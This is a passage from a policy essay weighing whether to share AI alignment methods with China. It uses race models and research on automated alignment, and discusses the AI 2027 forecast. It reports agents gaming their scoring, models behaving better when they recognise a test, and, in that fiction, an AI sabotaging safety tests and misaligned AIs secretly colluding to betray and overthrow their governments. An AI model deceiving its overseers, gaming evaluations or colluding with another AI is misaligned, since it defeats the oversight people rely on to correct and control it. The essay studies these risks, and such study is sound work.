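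A second purpose of the exchange would be to show each side how seriously the other takes the danger. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a risk, the Americans can check this by asking detailed questions, and the answers will often reveal whether anyone has done the work. This could correct each side's assumption that the other is ignoring safety altogether, which gives both countries a reason to race. Former American officials saw a more direct benefit in safety talks, which they said would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can presumably see that too, and may say less as a result.

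Sheehan's proposal is realistic because neither country has to trust the other or give up anything it wants. For the same reason, it would probably transfer only part of an alignment solution. Exchanging tests could help Chinese developers detect a misaligned model, but they would still need a way to correct it. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

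### Legal and commercial barriers

American export rules generally don't cover public information, so publishing a method is legally simpler than teaching it privately to a Chinese company. Universities and governments expect academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, look for military connections and find out whether export controls cover their work. A company planning a joint venture may face a government review of the investment. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks deal with the features of a particular technology. A researcher can look up whether the rules restrict a piece of encryption software, but will find much less guidance on whether an alignment method would help a rival build stronger AI.

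Trained models could be harder to share. In June, the US put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, showing it was willing to restrict models as well as chips. China's proposed controls on AI technology might also slow sharing from China if they covered safety tools.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, since a method that makes a model do what customers want is valuable to competitors as well as useful for safety. Even American companies find it difficult to cooperate. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models, which would have revealed much less than sharing their training methods. Competition law can be another obstacle, because regulators are suspicious of agreements between rival companies.

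Accusations of theft make sharing with China even harder. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists these accusations among the difficulties facing the official talks. Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of secretly distilling its models, and these companies are among those that would most need its alignment methods.

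## Would handing alignment solutions to China change the outcome?

A hand-over would help only if Chinese developers ended up with AI they could control. Several conditions would have to hold:

1. Somebody has an alignment method that works.
2. The method reaches Chinese developers before they build a dangerous system.
3. It works on their models.
4. They believe it isn't a trick.
5. Its alignment tax is low enough for them to pay.
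6. Other countries can see that they have adopted it.

Using a shared alignment method would make Chinese AI safer even if nobody abroad could see that China was using it. But if Americans couldn't tell, they would still fear an unsafe Chinese system and would have no more reason to slow down than before.

### Is there a solution to hand over?

Researchers are getting better at reducing faults they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten such faults, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the user wanted). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed training methods. They tried each method for about half an hour on a small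 open-weight model, checked its score, read one another's results and tried again, for up to two days.

On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. The comparison favors the agents, because they made about 150 attempts at each fault, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

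The agents reduced the faults but didn't eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A trial on a frontier model went better. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The improved model scored 65% in a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

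All this work depends on having a test, so the agents can't train away a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

AI is much worse at judging research that no test can settle. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time, but only on pairs chosen because the raters were confident and their scores were far apart. Before they discussed their ratings, they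 agreed 53% of the time, so even experts often disagree about which safety research is promising.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that follows from this. Alignment research done by AI could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company would then be confident that it had aligned its next model when it hadn't.

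Handing over a flawed alignment method would spread the flaw to both countries. Suppose the United States and China use different methods, each with an independent 20% chance of failing. There is then a 4% chance that both systems are misaligned and a 36% chance that at least one is. If they share one method that either works for both or fails for both, both chances become 20%. Sharing is therefore safer if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but riskier if an aligned system could contain a misaligned one.

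### Would it work in China, and in time?

The methods the agents found already work on some Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen was the test model for three of the ten faults. In a separate week-long experiment, agents reduced all ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model from Z.AI and a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Both models are older and much weaker than Kimi K3, so the methods might not work as well on China's best models.

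Chinese developers wouldn't need American models to use these methods. Chen and colleagues barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers, and 74% of the methods drew on the outputs of the model being trained, so using them wouldn't involve the distillation that American companies complain about. The code is also public, so this small part of alignment has already been shared. A Chinese company repeating the search would need a strong model to act as the researcher, but it could use its own.

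A country that is behind has more time to adopt an alignment method before it can build a dangerous system. If American developers found and shared a method two months before they could build such a system, and China was eight months behind, Chinese developers would have about ten months to learn it. An American slowdown could lengthen that time if it moved researchers to alignment and they found the method sooner.

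But the method might come too late for both countries. The agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took only half an hour. Some faults may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and testing fixes for those faults would take far longer. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

### Would Chinese developers use it?

China would have to trust an alignment solution before using it. A finished American model could contain a backdoor that no Chinese expert could find, but experts can read a written method and try it on their own chips. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples to improve Opus 4.8, few enough for a small team to read, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat model. Reading every example in the smaller set would make a trap harder to hide, though it wouldn't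 rule out a subtle one.

Trust also depends on what Beijing thinks the United States wants. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that China's leaders would have more room to take precautions if they believed that America didn't mean to use AI against the Communist Party's rule. If they believed it did, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington show good faith through work that helps everyone, such as fixing security flaws in open-source software. Anthropic would find it especially hard to win Beijing's trust, because it campaigns to cut off China's supply of chips.

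#### The cost

The methods the agents found seem to do little harm to a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any that clearly lowered a model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions, though they didn't measure the effect on other skills. Controlling a more powerful system could reduce its abilities much more.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), the leading American company shuts down an AI that speeds up its research 70-fold, because the AI is working against it. The replacement reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold. The company's Chinese rival suspects that its own AI is misaligned too, but can't risk falling further behind. It chooses a strategy meant to align the AI without much loss of performance, and the strategy fails.

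If both countries adopted an alignment method that slowed AI development, the gap between them might not change. Each would therefore want proof that the other was slowing down as much.

#### What Chinese developers have adopted so far

Chinese developers readily adopt Western methods that improve their products. Alibaba trained its first Qwen chat models with human feedback in 2023. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a late round of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Both companies had commercial reasons to use these methods.

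Chinese companies have been slower to adopt protections that customers don't pay for, as Colville's tests of their chatbots showed in late 2025. Beijing might change this by making a proven method compulsory, since Sheehan says China's AI policy specialists have no trouble adapting good ideas from the United States. But none of these examples shows that a Chinese company would give up much performance for the sake of control.

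Outsiders can download open-weight models without Beijing's permission and run the same kind of simulated audit that Chen and colleagues used, which relies on a free tool called Petri. However, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The models that matter most may also be ones that a company keeps for its own research, which outsiders can't download. To be confident about those, the United States would need inspectors inside Chinese companies or detailed records from them.

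### What would a hand-over be worth?

The earlier expected-value test gives a rough answer. In that example, a delay was worth 0.68. China had a 20% chance of being first, and its system had a 60% chance of being misaligned. If a hand-over cut the 60% to 20%, the value would rise to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.72.

But if the shared method also made Chinese AI more capable and raised China's chance of being first from 20% to 30%, the value would fall back to 0.68, erasing the gain.

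That calculation assumes that only the first system matters. If both countries finish their systems and either one could cause a catastrophe, sharing is worth far more:

| Policy | Only the first system matters | Both systems matter |
|---|---|---|
| Delay without a hand-over | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Delay with a hand-over | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| The same, but China's chance of being first rises to 30% | 0.68 | 0.54 |

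When both systems matter, handing over the solutions would be worthwhile even if it made China certain to finish first, because the value would still be 0.32. The case for sharing therefore depends heavily on whether the winner could stop the loser from finishing.

The figures also assume that China uses the method. If the chance that it does were only 50%, the value when only the first system matters would be 0.70. The gain would then disappear once sharing raised China's chance of being first to 24%.

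Sharing alignment solutions with China also makes slowing down easier to justify. Without sharing, slowing down is better than racing as long as it keeps China's chance of being first below 25%. If China gets the solutions whether the United States slows down or races, that limit rises to about 33%, because China getting there first would be less dangerous.

### Could sharing make the race more reckless?

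The calculation above doesn't account for developers becoming less careful once they have a better method. RAND feared that safer AI would tempt China to use it for riskier jobs. In Armstrong's race model, a shared method can also tempt a follower to race.

With an edge of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI in that model had a 40% chance of being safe. We can extend the model with a method that gives an AI a 25% chance of being safe before its developer makes any further effort, so further effort can reduce only the remaining 75% chance that it is unsafe. This extension is an illustration, not a published result, and it assumes that the leader always wins.

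If only the leader has the method, it can raise its effort to 0.52. Its AI then has a 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.52 = 0.64 chance of being safe. The follower could catch up by cutting its own safety to 0.32. But it values the leader's success at half its own, so it would gain nothing and does not compete.

If both have the method, the follower can make no further safety effort and still have a 25% chance of a safe AI. That makes racing more attractive, and the leader can no longer deter it by being careful. The leader has to limit its safety effort to 0.2, the size of its edge, so that the follower can't overtake it even by making no effort. The leader's AI then has a 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40 chance of being safe, the same as if nobody had found the method.

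Better methods give better results:

| Chance of safety the method guarantees | Overall safety if only the leader has it | Overall safety if both have it |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

When both teams have the method, a weak one can leave everyone slightly less safe, but a strong one is still well worth having. Secrecy always looks best in the table, but only because the leader always wins. The follower never builds its system, so giving it the method can do no good. A hand-over is mainly meant to protect against cases where China wins or both countries finish, which this example leaves out.

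Sharing could also make the two sides less hostile. If both teams had the 0.25 method, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.23 for overall safety to return to 0.64, which is a lot to expect from one technical exchange. But the temptation to race would be weaker than in the model if Chinese developers already put little effort into safety, because they would have little left to cut.

### Aligned to whom?

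A system aligned to its operator pursues the operator's aims, good or bad, and alignment methods don't determine whose orders it should follow. If the operator is a security ministry that wants to track dissidents, an aligned system will track them more reliably than a misaligned one.

The recipient could also use only parts of a method. One of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues worked on was revealing or acting on personal information when the model shouldn't. A government that wanted AI for surveillance could leave out the training against that fault and keep the training against deception and power seeking.

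This makes the value of an aligned Chinese system, v, much more important here than in the choice between racing and delay. When only the first system matters, the hand-over in the example gains 0.2 × 0.4 × v, or 0.08 × v, which is 0.04 when v is 0.5 and nothing when v is zero. For someone who thinks lasting Communist Party rule would be worse than a loss of control, v is negative and the hand-over does harm.

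In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argued that people worry too much about who would control an aligned superintelligence, because it would create so much wealth that its owner would have little reason to oppress anyone. He thought Xi Jinping had put Uighurs in camps out of fear of a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with superintelligence. In his view, any leader who wasn't a sadist would probably let people enjoy the benefits.

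Alexander's argument applies only after a ruler has become invulnerable. Before then, a government could use aligned AI to crush the opponents it still feared. Afterwards, people would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill, which would be weak protection in any country.

*AI 2027* raises the same problem for the United States. A few executives could secretly train an AI to be loyal to them, or a president could claim the right to command it. *AI 2027* points out that if developers can align AI to particular people, they can very likely align it to the law instead. If the United States gave China an alignment method, Beijing would decide which of these to do with it.

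Plan A doesn't require the two countries to agree on values. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that each country would probably give its aligned AI that country's values, or let companies and individuals choose. The AI systems would then settle conflicts by bargaining.

### Publish, bargain or wait?

The simplest way to share a method is to publish it. Chinese developers could then examine it in their own time, without negotiations. Amodei has long relied on publication to spread safety work through the industry, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt what Anthropic publishes, and he thinks competition for staff encourages them to. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

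That pressure is probably much weaker in China, where few engineers are choosing between Anthropic and Moonshot. Publishing a method also gives the United States no say in how others use it, and can't be undone. Publication suits methods that add little to capabilities, and methods that improve safety enough to outweigh any help they give a rival.

#### Sharing in return for verified limits

The United States could instead offer its alignment methods in exchange for verifiable limits on Chinese AI development. This would address the main drawback in both calculations. If the limits stopped China from using the shared methods to catch up, its chance of being first would stay at 20%, and sharing them would keep its full value. Limits on both sides would also reduce the temptation to race.

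Brundage and Werner favour combining competition and cooperation in this way. They expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, regardless of export controls, and want the United States to share safety lessons "where appropriate" while continuing to compete. The two countries would probably check each other's commitments by tracking the use of computing power. Brundage and Werner wanted a deal before Beijing put its full industrial strength into AI, because they thought China could build a five-to-ten-gigawatt data centre much faster than America could.

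Plan A goes furthest in sharing because it includes open publication of research. Friedman doubts that Washington would accept its terms. He thinks a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would also fail, because he expects Beijing to see it as containment rather than arms control.

Sheehan opposes a deal in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for China doing more on safety, and he would walk away from talks if that was all Beijing wanted. He argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that treats it as a concession won't do it well. The same problem could arise if China accepted an alignment method only as part of a deal.

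A threat to withhold the method would also be hard to believe. If China refused the limits, the United States would often still be better off sharing the method, because unsafe Chinese AI would endanger Americans too. Methods that mostly prevent a loss of control are therefore of little use in bargaining, and the United States might as well publish them. Methods that also improve capabilities are more suitable for a trade, because the United States has a reason to withhold them.

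#### A deal late in the race

The United States could also wait until the danger was obvious to both sides. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes how that might go. By December 2027, the leading American company has lost its two-month lead because of a decision to put alignment first. China wants a joint slowdown, but neither government trusts the technology for checking one, and they reach no agreement. The following month, the Americans build an aligned AI, and they slowly pull ahead again because they have five times as much compute.

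In June 2028, American diplomats tell China that its AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and refuse. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. China runs them, and the results are reassuring. But the AI may have sabotaged them, since it has been in charge of the data centres' security.

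The two AI systems make the deal instead. In July the Chinese AI secretly admits to the American one that it is misaligned and offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. The AIs design a treaty for the governments to sign, enforced by a new AI that both countries install on new chips. China's leaders don't know about the real bargain. Around 2030 the AIs help overthrow them, and other countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls.

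By its own account, the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation, and makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. The secret bargain is the most speculative part, while the failed offer in June is easier to imagine. By then the Americans have had an aligned AI for five months, and China depends on a suspect AI to protect the computers used to test that AI. If the Americans had offered the tests before China relied on its AI for security, Chinese experts could have trusted the results. Beijing might still have suspected a trick, and in the story it would have been right to worry about what America would do with its AI.
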